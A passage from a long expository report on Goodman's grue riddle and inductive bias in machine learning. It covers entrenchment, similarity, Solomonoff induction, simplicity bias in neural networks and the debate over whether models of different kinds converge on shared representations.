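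The riddle is a problem for the part of the structure assumption that this report calls identification. There is a fact about which animal is in each photo, networks can learn to recognise cats, and cats still look like cats when a corner pixel is yellow. But the training data don't distinguish the rule people want from its rival. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the riddle about persistence, because whether a relation has persisted depends on which relation one had in mind. A grue-speaker who is right about emeralds would say that the relation between emeralds and "grue" persists through 2030 and that only the relation to "green" breaks down.

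More varied data can rule out some of the alternative rules that fit a training set, but never all of them. In the pixel case, a single correctly labelled photo with a yellow pixel rules out one of the two rules. But every dataset has something constant in it. For example, every training photo dates from before the model's release, so the rule "cat before the release date, dog afterwards" fits any possible training set.

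### Does it help to prefer rules that use few features?

Aaronson and colleagues propose that learners should favour sparse rules, which depend on few features of the input, and they prove a theorem about when such rules carry over to new sources. In their model of the emerald case, each stone has two features, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The "green" rule uses only e, predicting green when e is 1, while the "grue" rule uses both e and t, so the learner should prefer "green".

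A grue-speaker can describe the same stones with a different second feature, e*, which equals e before the critical date and 1 − e after it. Then the "grue" rule depends only on e*, while the "green" rule depends on both e* and t. Which rule is sparser therefore depends on the features one started with. Aaronson and colleagues accept this, and the first part of their account is that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. They also extend the idea to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. But e* is the XOR of e and t, which is not a weighted sum, so the extension doesn't cover the grue-speaker's change of features.

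In the pixel example, whether sparsity favours "cat" over its rival depends on the choice of features. If "animal" is a feature, "cat" uses one feature and its rival uses two. But a camera supplies pixels, and if the best rule for recognising cats looks at every pixel, including the top-left one, both rules use the same number of features and sparsity gives no reason to prefer either.

### Entrenchment

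Goodman's own answer depends on how people have used words in the past. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often made predictions using it, or using another word for the same things. People have made many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue", so "green" is much better entrenched.

His rule applies to hypotheses that have some evidence for them, no evidence against them and some cases left to examine. If two such hypotheses conflict, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it overrides all its rivals. If two conflicting hypotheses are equally well entrenched, neither is projectible. "All emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue" because "green" is better entrenched than "grue".

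This does break the symmetry, since the two languages have the same form but different histories, but it does so only for us. A community that had always spoken of grue and bleen would expect blue emeralds in 2030 if it followed the same rule. Its predictions up to then would have succeeded exactly as often as ours, so no one could tell from the track records which community was mistaken.

Goodman was content with this because he thought nobody could meet Hume's demand for a justification. In his view, we justify even a rule of logic by checking it against the particular inferences we accept, adjusting both until they agree. He thought induction could be supported in the same way and needed no other support. Entrenchment would then be a description of which inductions we accept, and a fairly good one.

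Entrenchment is a weaker guide to the next case, since a word can be well entrenched and still be a poor basis for prediction. "Jade" is an old word, but it covers two different minerals, so we may learn nothing about one piece of jade from the chemical make-up of another. A network that starts from random weights also has no past projections to draw on. Engineers can give it features that worked in earlier models, which is close to Goodman's advice, but Ebtekar and colleagues' result about past problems applies here too.

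### Similarity and the ugly duckling

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), W. V. Quine held that an induction gets its support from the similarity between its instances. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue, so green emeralds support a prediction about the next emerald and grue ones don't.

But it is hard to say what makes two things similar. Quine saw that counting shared properties works only if there are fewer properties than sets of things, because any two things are both members of any number of sets. The ugly duckling theorem makes this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace it to Satosi Watanabe's 1969 work and regard it as a forerunner of the no-free-lunch theorems.

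In the pixel example, let a property be any selection from the four kinds of photo, including all or none of them. Each kind is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. A property that two given kinds share must include both of them and may or may not include each of the other two, so any two kinds share 2 × 2 = 4 properties. Here are the four shared properties for two of the pairs.

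| Cat with red pixel, cat with yellow pixel | Cat with red pixel, dog with yellow pixel |
|---|---|
| is a cat | is a cat with red or a dog with yellow |
| is a cat or has red | is a dog or has red |
| is a cat or has yellow | is a cat or has yellow |
| is any of the four | is any of the four |

The two cats share four properties, and so does every other pair, including a cat and a dog with different pixels. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of photo and 256 properties, of which every pair shares 64. The proportion is a quarter for any number of features. If all properties count equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two distinguishable swans are to each other.

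Counting only the basic features, "cat" and "red", and leaving out the compounds would require a way to decide which features are basic. Let "match" stand for the first property in the right-hand column. Someone could describe every photo by "match" and "red" without losing information, since a photo shows a cat if it is a match with a red pixel or a non-match with a yellow one.

This choice can reverse a prediction. A nearest-neighbour learner gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Suppose it has been trained on a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog, each with a red pixel, and is now given a photo of a cat with a yellow pixel. If the features are "cat" and "red", the new photo differs from the training cat in one feature and from the training dog in two, so the learner predicts "cat". If the same photos are described by "match" and "red", the new photo differs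 from the training cat in both features, because the training cat is a match and has a red pixel, while the new photo is not a match and has a yellow one. It differs from the training dog only in the pixel, so the same learner predicts "dog".

We also can't start from bare similarity and work out the features afterwards. Carnap tried something like this, starting only with which experiences are partly alike. He grouped experiences that were all partly like one another, expecting each group to correspond to a quality such as a colour. Goodman found that this fails when one quality always accompanies another. If green appears only on striped bars that also contain black, every green bar falls into the group for black, and green never gets its own group. Someone trying to pick out the cat photos in an album would have the same difficulty if the cats were always indoors.

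Quine's response to the problem of defining similarity was partly biological. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012), he calls a sense of similarity "one of man's animal endowments" and attributes it to natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Scientists then improve on it. Things of the same colour strike us as alike, but scientists find no deep likeness between them. Zoologists can measure how recently animals shared a common ancestor instead of calling them similar.

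This explains why people say "green" and not "grue". As a justification, it has the same problem as Ebtekar and colleagues' population of creatures. Natural selection has so far operated only before 2030, and until then a creature that sorts things by grue survives just as well as one that sorts them by green. To justify preferring green, we must also assume that the similarities our ancestors relied on are real and will continue. That assumption is about the world, and changing our vocabulary doesn't affect whether it is true.

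### Natural properties and symmetry-breaking facts

David Lewis makes this kind of claim when he distinguishes abundant properties, which are as plentiful as sets, from sparse or natural ones, which mark real similarities between things. If only natural properties count, the ugly duckling theorem no longer applies, because most of the 16 properties are excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on kinds makes a similar point about induction in general. A charged water droplet and a rubbed balloon hardly belong to one kind, but both can support the law that positively charged objects repel one another, because charge is a natural property.

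A grue-speaker will say that grue is the natural property. Lewis can answer that one of the two speakers is wrong, whatever words they use. This improves on entrenchment, which allows both to be right by their own standards. But every emerald observed before 2030 fits both views, so a learner that has only those emeralds can't find out which speaker is wrong.

John Norton thinks that Goodman's argument proves less than it seems to. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) argues that the riddle depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies. If some fact breaks the symmetry, an account of induction may use that fact. If no fact does, even after we translate the whole of science into grue-like terms, then the two descriptions are either different notations for the same facts or differ in a way that nobody can express, so no account of induction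 should have to choose between them.

This is convincing for the pixel example. The two rules differ in more than notation, since they give different answers about a photo that anyone could take today. Facts about the world also separate them. A corner pixel records the light from one small part of a scene, and changing it doesn't change the species of the animal in the middle, whatever vocabulary a grue-speaker uses. But the training photos don't contain that fact, so a learner that has only those photos can't use it.

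Carnap's test relies on the form of a language and entrenchment relies on its history, and a grue-speaker can use either to defend "grue". Quine, Lewis and Norton rely instead on facts about the world. Sparsity does too, once someone has to say which features are distinguished. In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, Norton also cites the failure of every attempt at a universal formal theory of induction as a reason to reject general rules.

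### Putting knowledge into the categories

The practical advice that follows is to choose the categories in a dataset carefully. Li (2023), in *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, argues for this in *Minds and Machines*. A data ontology is the way people make categories and turn information into data. Li draws three problems from Goodman's riddle and finds each of them in machine-learning practice:

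- Many rules can fit the same data equally well. Practitioners call this the Rashomon effect.
- Rules that fit equally well can give opposite answers later on. Practitioners call this underspecification, and the two rules about cats are an example.
- No method does better than another on average, which is the no-free-lunch theorem again.

Li's remedy is to design categories that agree with what people already know about the phenomenon, and Li gives examples from climate science. The calendar is a simple illustration. A table that numbers the months from 1 to 12 puts December and January as far apart as possible. A modeller who knows that seasons repeat can record each month as a position on a circle, which puts December next to January. This requires no new measurements, and it makes rules that cover winter as one continuous season easier to learn.

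In the pixel case, cropping the corner out of every photo could solve the problem. The XOR rule then drops out of the hypothesis class, because its second input is gone. But someone has to think of cropping that corner first, and a photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million places where a similar accident could happen. Cropping also wouldn't remove a rival rule that depends on a property of the whole picture, such as the lighting.

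Other philosophers agree that the choice of categories matters. Lim (2020), in *Philosophy through Machine Learning*, teaches Goodman's riddle using feature engineering, which means choosing and constructing a model's inputs. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning can't begin an inference without concepts or theory, and that the ideal of learning without theory has harmed the sciences that use it. Even someone who feeds raw pixels to a network has chosen pixels as the input and, usually, an architecture that treats neighbouring pixels as related.

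Li's remedy leads to the same regress as Sober's local assumptions, since the knowledge used to choose the categories came from earlier inductions, which had grue-like rivals of their own. The remedy can also do harm if that knowledge is wrong. Before Lavoisier, a careful chemist who designed a dataset from the best theory of the day would have included a category for phlogisticated air, a kind of gas that doesn't exist.

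## Is the world simple in a way that suits general-purpose learners?

A modeller who knows that seasons repeat can build that knowledge into the data, but one kind of neural network now handles images, text and tables with little such help. The usual explanation is that the tasks people care about are a tiny, orderly subset of all possible tasks, and that neural networks tend to learn rules with the same kind of order. If so, the no-free-lunch theorems, though true, matter little in practice, because they average over a vast number of disorderly tasks that nobody encounters.

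### How physics limits the number of parameters

A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each form, which is far more entries than there are atoms in the universe (about 10^78). Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters (adjustable numbers) tell cats from dogs quite well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) attribute this success to the physical processes that produce the data.

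Take a microphone that records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. We want a formula for the probability of any given recording. Physicists would work with the negative logarithm of that probability, which plays the part of an energy, and write it as a sum of products of the pressures. Without restrictions, the sum could have infinitely many terms. Common features of physical systems reduce it:

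- **Low order.** The products in physical laws typically involve no more than two to four quantities at a time. With a limit of two, the formula has 501,501 coefficients.
- **Locality.** Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. If we keep only products of neighbouring moments, a few thousand coefficients remain.
- **Symmetry.** If the same law holds at every moment, the coefficients repeat, and three numbers are enough.

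Many processes also build complicated data in simple steps. For example, an animal's species influences its shape and posture, these determine an image, and a background is then added. Lin and colleagues argue that a network with many layers can undo such steps one at a time. They also prove that adding layers can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Multiplying 20 numbers takes over a million neurons in a single hidden layer, but only about 80 in a deeper network that multiplies them in pairs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis in the same tradition, also treats locality and the building of wholes from parts as key principles.

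The argument shows that a small network for a task can exist, but not that training will find it. Simple physics can also produce complicated data. Lin and colleagues point out that discarding some of the variables in a simple system generally leaves the rest with a complicated distribution. A table of loan applicants, for example, leaves out nearly everything that determines whether they repay. Lin and colleagues expect only that drawings, text and music resemble natural data. A computer that scrambles passwords also obeys simple physical laws, but its output looks random.

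### Compressing the labels

One can also look for order in the data directly. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical series of coin flips needs a program about as long as the series itself. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length can be printed by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string.

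Nobody can compute this quantity in general, but any successful compression gives an upper limit on it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained classifiers as compressors. If a classifier assigns the correct label probability p, recording that label takes about −log₂ p bits. Written out in full, 10,000 cat-or-dog labels take 10,000 bits. With a classifier that assigns every correct label a probability of 95%, they take about 740 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two standard image collections and most of the tables they tried. For the images, they could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the labels were random.

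Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a network's bias suits data it was not built for. A convolutional network is designed for images and treats neighbouring pixels as related. They converted tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The network still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its performance.

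Language models showed a similar bias. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from the formula (2 + i) × i, with i going from 0 to 3. GPT-3's training text could have taught it this preference, but untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive strings such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones.

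The compressed labels are weaker evidence than they seem. A classifier that predicts well and is small compared with the dataset will always compress the labels, so the compression is largely another measure of the classifier's success. The tables and the untrained models are stronger evidence, because the bias was there before the network was trained on the data.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

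If networks succeed because they favour simple rules, weakening that preference should make them worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using a problem small enough to analyse in detail. Each input has seven yes-or-no features, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible rules that give each input a yes-or-no answer. They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They measured each rule's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers could be compressed, using a measure based on a standard compression method. Simple rules appeared exponentially more often than complex ones.

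With one type of artificial neuron, larger random starting weights weaken this bias. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with a strong or weak bias on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. When the target rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes than those with the stronger bias.

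Even in the networks with the weaker bias, the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule. This was not enough to keep complex rules from outweighing simple ones, because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To offset that growth, a rule's probability has to fall by about half with each extra bit. The networks with the stronger bias came close to this, which made all levels of complexity about equally likely overall.

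The bias found in networks with random weights might have vanished once training began. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) checked this in an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, by combining the bias of the random networks with how well rules of each complexity fit the data. The result matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, for training sets of different sizes.

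This is the best evidence of the three, because Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the target separately and changed the bias themselves. But 128 inputs are very few compared with the number of possible photographs.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned Occam's razor into a complete method of prediction. Suppose someone records whether each morning's oatmeal is tasty (1) or not (0) and wants to predict the next digit.

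1. Choose a general-purpose programming language and treat every program in it as a hypothesis. Each program prints some sequence of digits.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one millionth.
3. Remove every program whose output contradicts the record. The others keep their relative weights, as Bayesian updating requires.
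4. Predict each possible next digit in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it.

*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formulas. The probability of a record x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length. The probability that the digit a comes next is P(xa)/P(x).

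Infinitely many programs fit the record 010101. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two, a 10-bit program that alternates forever and a 15-bit program that prints a 1 next. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method predicts 0 with a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

The method has a guarantee about log loss. A forecaster who gives the actual outcome probability p loses −log₂ p bits, so a 50% forecast always loses one bit. If a rival forecaster has weight 2^(−k) in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the rival gives it. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most k bits higher than the rival's, however long the sequence is. If k is 1,000, the average excess over a million forecasts is at most 0.001 bits per forecast. Schurz's meta-inductivist has a similar guarantee, but only for a finite list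 of methods, whereas Solomonoff's mixture includes every method a computer can carry out.

However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's own method, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and no general procedure can identify them all. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable forecaster, a simple program can calculate its forecast at each step and then print a digit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The forecaster never learns to predict the resulting sequence.

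One can compute better and better approximations to Solomonoff's forecasts. Sterkenburg (2026) objects in *Solomonoff Induction* that someone who needs a forecast by tomorrow must decide when to stop computing. If a computer can follow the stopping rule, the result is another computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Supporters reply that a program can translate any general-purpose language into any other, so changing languages adds at most the translator's length to a program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even if the language is a terrible choice.

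But the translator can be any length. A 100-bit translator can change a rule's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite set of rules that fit a finite record, and any order one chooses for them, some language ranks the rules by simplicity in that order. A grue-speaker could therefore use a language in which "grue" is a single symbol and "green" needs a paragraph-long definition.

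We can present any preference as a preference for simplicity. Someone who gives an outcome a probability p can assign it a code of about log₂(1/p) bits, so the outcomes they consider most likely have the shortest codes and count as the simplest. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this point and remark that "simplicity" seems to cover any preference we might have.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's method as a general account of induction. Critics have attacked this defence from several directions:

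- Sterkenburg argues that simplicity does no work in the guarantee. What matters is that every computable forecaster gets some positive weight. One can define the same family of mixtures without mentioning short programs at all.
- Sven Neth argues that supporters face a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. They answer the problem of incomputability by pointing to approximations, and the problem of language by saying that different versions agree in the long run. But the computable approximations need not agree in the long run, so supporters cannot give both answers together.
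- Daniel Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), criticises a related defence, which relies on the theorems that favour small hypothesis classes, whether or not the rules in them are simple.

These objections don't undermine Mingard and colleagues' experiment, because they chose their measure of complexity first and then found that it predicted how well networks would do. Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that describing the network's bias as an approximation to Solomonoff's makes the finding any more informative.

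### Accessible instead of simple

Ebtekar and colleagues replace an absolute measure of simplicity with *accessibility*. They take from Schurz the idea that a learner only has to compete with methods that someone could actually use. For example, a program that contained next year's football results would beat every forecaster, but nobody can write it now.

What people can use depends on the information they already have, which Ebtekar and colleagues call their information vantage point. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, one may have to send the whole play. A one-line command is enough if they have an internet connection, and the title is enough if they know the play by heart.

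Formally, the learner has a standard computer and a store of data q that its programs can consult. It then follows Solomonoff's method, so a long program that already exists in q costs little more than the instruction to fetch it. Let x be the data to predict, p the code of a rival forecaster, and L the total log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

L(learner) − L(rival) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the standard computer. The term I(p : x | q) is the information that the rival's code holds about the data beyond what is in q. It is the number of bits needed to describe x with access to q, minus the number needed with access to both q and p. The rival can therefore do better than the learner only to the extent that its code already contained information about the answers.

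Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and the rival's code happens to list all the results. The rival loses nothing, while the learner loses about 1,000 bits, the amount of information in the list. If the rival instead has a million lines of code irrelevant to the data, its advantage is at most about c, whereas Solomonoff's original bound would allow a gap as large as the length of that code. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to produce a well-informed rival from q, so designing a much better forecaster takes new information or luck.

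For the numbers 0 to 18, this gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic that fits the same three observations. The size of their classes could not give one. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can easily write a program that picks f(x) = x after the first observation. We can't single out the cubic until we have seen all three, because its formula contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11. Specifying three of the 19 inputs takes about ten extra bits, since there are 969 ways to choose them. That makes the cubic's weight roughly a thousand times smaller, unless something in q already singles out those numbers.

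This is better than appealing to simplicity alone, because a learner's vantage point is a fact about its situation, not a matter of taste. But the choice between rival vocabularies still depends on history, as it does with Goodman's entrenchment, and the theorem's guarantee would apply equally to a community whose records and software all used grue-like terms. Ebtekar and colleagues say that their learner may predict badly, but they prove that no realistic alternative would do much better.

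The proof also covers only log loss, which lets a forecaster hedge with probabilities. If the learner must answer yes or no, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time, even though one of the two constant answers, "always yes" or "always no", would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

They also see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate their ideal learner. Sterkenburg's chapter contains an objection to claims of this kind. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if one chooses a suitable language and time limit. To support the claim, one must therefore fix the language before looking at the systems.

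### When a preference for simple rules hurts

A simple model does well when the assumption that makes it simple is true. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) compares an untested drug with aspirin. If most new drugs do nothing, it is sensible to assume at first that the untested one does nothing. But aspirin has known effects on the body, so a model that allows for several side effects may predict better than one that assumes none. Overly simple models can also show patterns that are not there. For example, some models of brain activity show rhythms when the activity is only changing slowly.

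Dubova and colleagues, however, find little evidence that complex models predict reoffending, or the future of fragile families, better than models with a few important variables. So neither simple nor complex models are always better.

Mingard and colleagues' networks show the same dependence on the task. When the target rule was very complex, the strong bias towards simple rules gave little advantage, and all the networks did poorly. A learner restricted to rules simpler than the target usually could not even fit the training data.

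*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a simple rule scores well on a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades, it probably relies on superficial cues that will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

A task that takes only a short program can also be hard for a network to carry out or learn. Goldblum and colleagues note that standard transformers, the design behind current language models, cannot carry out many short algorithms because they spend limited computation on each input. The password scrambler is a more extreme case. Its program is short, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but no practical learner can recover the passwords. The optimistic view therefore holds only if the world is simple in a way that networks can find with limited time and data, which is a stronger condition than short programs being able to describe it.

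### Does "the world is simple" explain anything?

If "simple" just means "easy for neural networks to learn", then saying that networks succeed because the world is simple only repeats that they succeed. An explanation needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on whether networks succeed. Lin and colleagues' counts of coefficients are such a measure, and so is the compression measure in the experiment with 128 inputs. The case is weaker for photographs and text, because much of the evidence that their labels are simple comes from networks that have already learned to predict those labels.

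Ebtekar and colleagues also challenge Goldblum and colleagues to say what the low complexity is relative to and why we should expect it. If we expect it because past datasets had it, the counting argument about past problems applies again. So the simplicity of the world might explain why networks have succeeded so far, but their success does not prove that the next dataset will be simple.

The optimistic view would lose support if networks with a weakened bias did just as well on photographs and text, or if general-purpose models kept doing worse than specialised ones as they entered new fields. So far the trend has mostly been towards general-purpose models, and Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers replaced separate designs for vision and language. But well-known datasets may make the optimistic view look stronger than it is, because people have less reason to publish or reuse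 data in which no method finds a pattern.

Even if the view is right, it mainly supports the claim that learning is possible. Goldblum and colleagues explicitly separate their claim from the question of how well a model performs on inputs from a different source. A rule can be simple, fit every example and still be wrong. In the family album of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, for example, a rule that detects indoor scenes may well be simpler than one that detects cats.

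## Do trained models find structure that is really in the world?

A network that detects indoor scenes can score as well on the family album as one that detects cats, so the score alone doesn't show which a network has learned to detect. To find out, researchers can compare the network with others or test it on a new question about the same subject.

If networks with different designs and different training data come to represent the same things as similar, the quirks of one design or dataset can't explain what they share, but the world might. We reason about witnesses in the same way. If two people who have never met describe the same car, the best explanation is usually that there was such a car. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both read the same newspaper report first, and agreement between networks is weaker evidence if their training data share a source.

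### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Inside a network, each input becomes a list of numbers, called its representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Here the photographs and sentences are the shadows. (The natural abstraction hypothesis, which a later section covers, makes a similar claim about concepts.)

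The fifth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the fifth number in another's, so comparing the lists directly is useless. But one can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues did this with *neighbour overlap*, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. Take one picture and find the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model.
2. Take its caption and find the ten other captions closest to it in the language model.
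3. Count how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Three matches give a score of 0.3.
4. Do this for every picture and average the scores.

*Kernel alignment* uses all the similarities and not only the closest ones. Each model supplies a table K, called a kernel, with a similarity for every pair of inputs. After centring both tables around zero, one computes

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖),

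where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. It equals 1 if the two tables are the same apart from their scale.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned only from text. But the neighbour overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or reflects major differences.

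They expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, because larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and because of the preference for simple solutions described in the previous section. They also prove it for an idealised world. There, a learner practises telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The best solution gives two observations a and b the similarity

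log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

Suppose cats appear at 1% of moments, sofas at 2%, and both together at 0.5%. If cats and sofas appeared independently, they would coincide at only 0.02% of moments, so the ratio in the brackets is 0.5/0.02 = 25. The ratio is the same whether a camera or a writer records the events, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on words end up with the same similarities.

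The proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost, but real data don't meet this requirement. "A cat on a sofa" fits countless photographs, and probably no photograph would convey a belief in free speech. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory to a family of methods in practical use, which learn by predicting one view of something from another. Their solutions for different kinds of data coincide up to a rotation, provided that the data depict one world and the paired views relate the same states of it. Both theorems assume a common world behind the data, so evidence that real networks have found one must come from measurements.

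### Do larger networks only look more alike?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that the measurements are flawed because similarity scores rise with network size, even if the networks have nothing in common.

Width, the number of entries in each list, can raise CKA by chance. Suppose two models give each of 1,000 inputs a list of random numbers. Their CKA is about 0.09 with 100 numbers per list and about 0.5 with 1,000. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance results is usually higher than the best of 50.

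Width distorts neighbour overlap much less. If two models are unrelated, each of a picture's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.01, however wide the networks are. Huh and colleagues found a score of 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level.

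To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeat the comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find a threshold c that chance results rarely exceed. A raw score s above c becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), and anything below c becomes zero. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

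After this calibration, CKA and other global measures largely stopped rising with model size. Neighbour overlap still rose, although the models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other, and they name this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

### How fine is the agreement?

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a red car may be another car simply because there are few cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The vision model's nearest neighbour could now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

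That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at this size. But two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The overlap between pictures and text stayed stable only when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

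They also found that newer language models do not continue the original trend when measured by performance on reasoning tests, because their agreement with vision models levels off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds, as they did, that a model of pictures and a model of text remain much less alike than two models of the same kind of data.

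Another dispute is about the contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap looks at nearby inputs and ignores distances, while CKA looks at all inputs and depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, so the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs using the smallest possible total length, which forms a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. This measure rose with model capability even after calibration. The rise flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match closely, and the same happened with neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues therefore think models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far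 apart they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Every spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one.

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold comes from the layers that score highest on shuffled data, which may not be the layers where the models really agree. This alone can give larger models a higher threshold. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from features of each model on its own. When they calibrated a fixed layer instead of the best match, either in the middle of the network or at the end,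 the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. The agreement about neighbours in small collections is better supported, because nobody in the dispute has made it disappear.

They attribute the collapse in the larger collection at least partly to scale, since a picture's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues also treat the larger collection as a finer test, so this explanation is compatible with theirs. But scale alone doesn't explain why a pair of vision models does so much better on that test than a vision model paired with a language model.

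*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that the part that models share is a record of which attributes each object has. A cat is furry and four-legged in every model, but one model may give more weight to fur and another to legs. Objects with many attributes in common are then neighbours in all good models, though the exact distances between them vary. This would explain why the evidence is stronger for shared neighbours than for shared distances.

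### Shared data and shared design

The models in this argument are not independent, because most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text and have the same basic design. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The table gives average CKA scores, which are comparable only within a row.

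| What differs | More alike | Less alike |
|---|---|---|
| Training | untrained models: 0.864 | trained models: 0.612 |
| Difficulty | problems most models got wrong: 0.897 | problems most models got right: 0.830 |
| Stage of processing | layers before signs of a correct answer appear: 0.875 | later layers: 0.274 |

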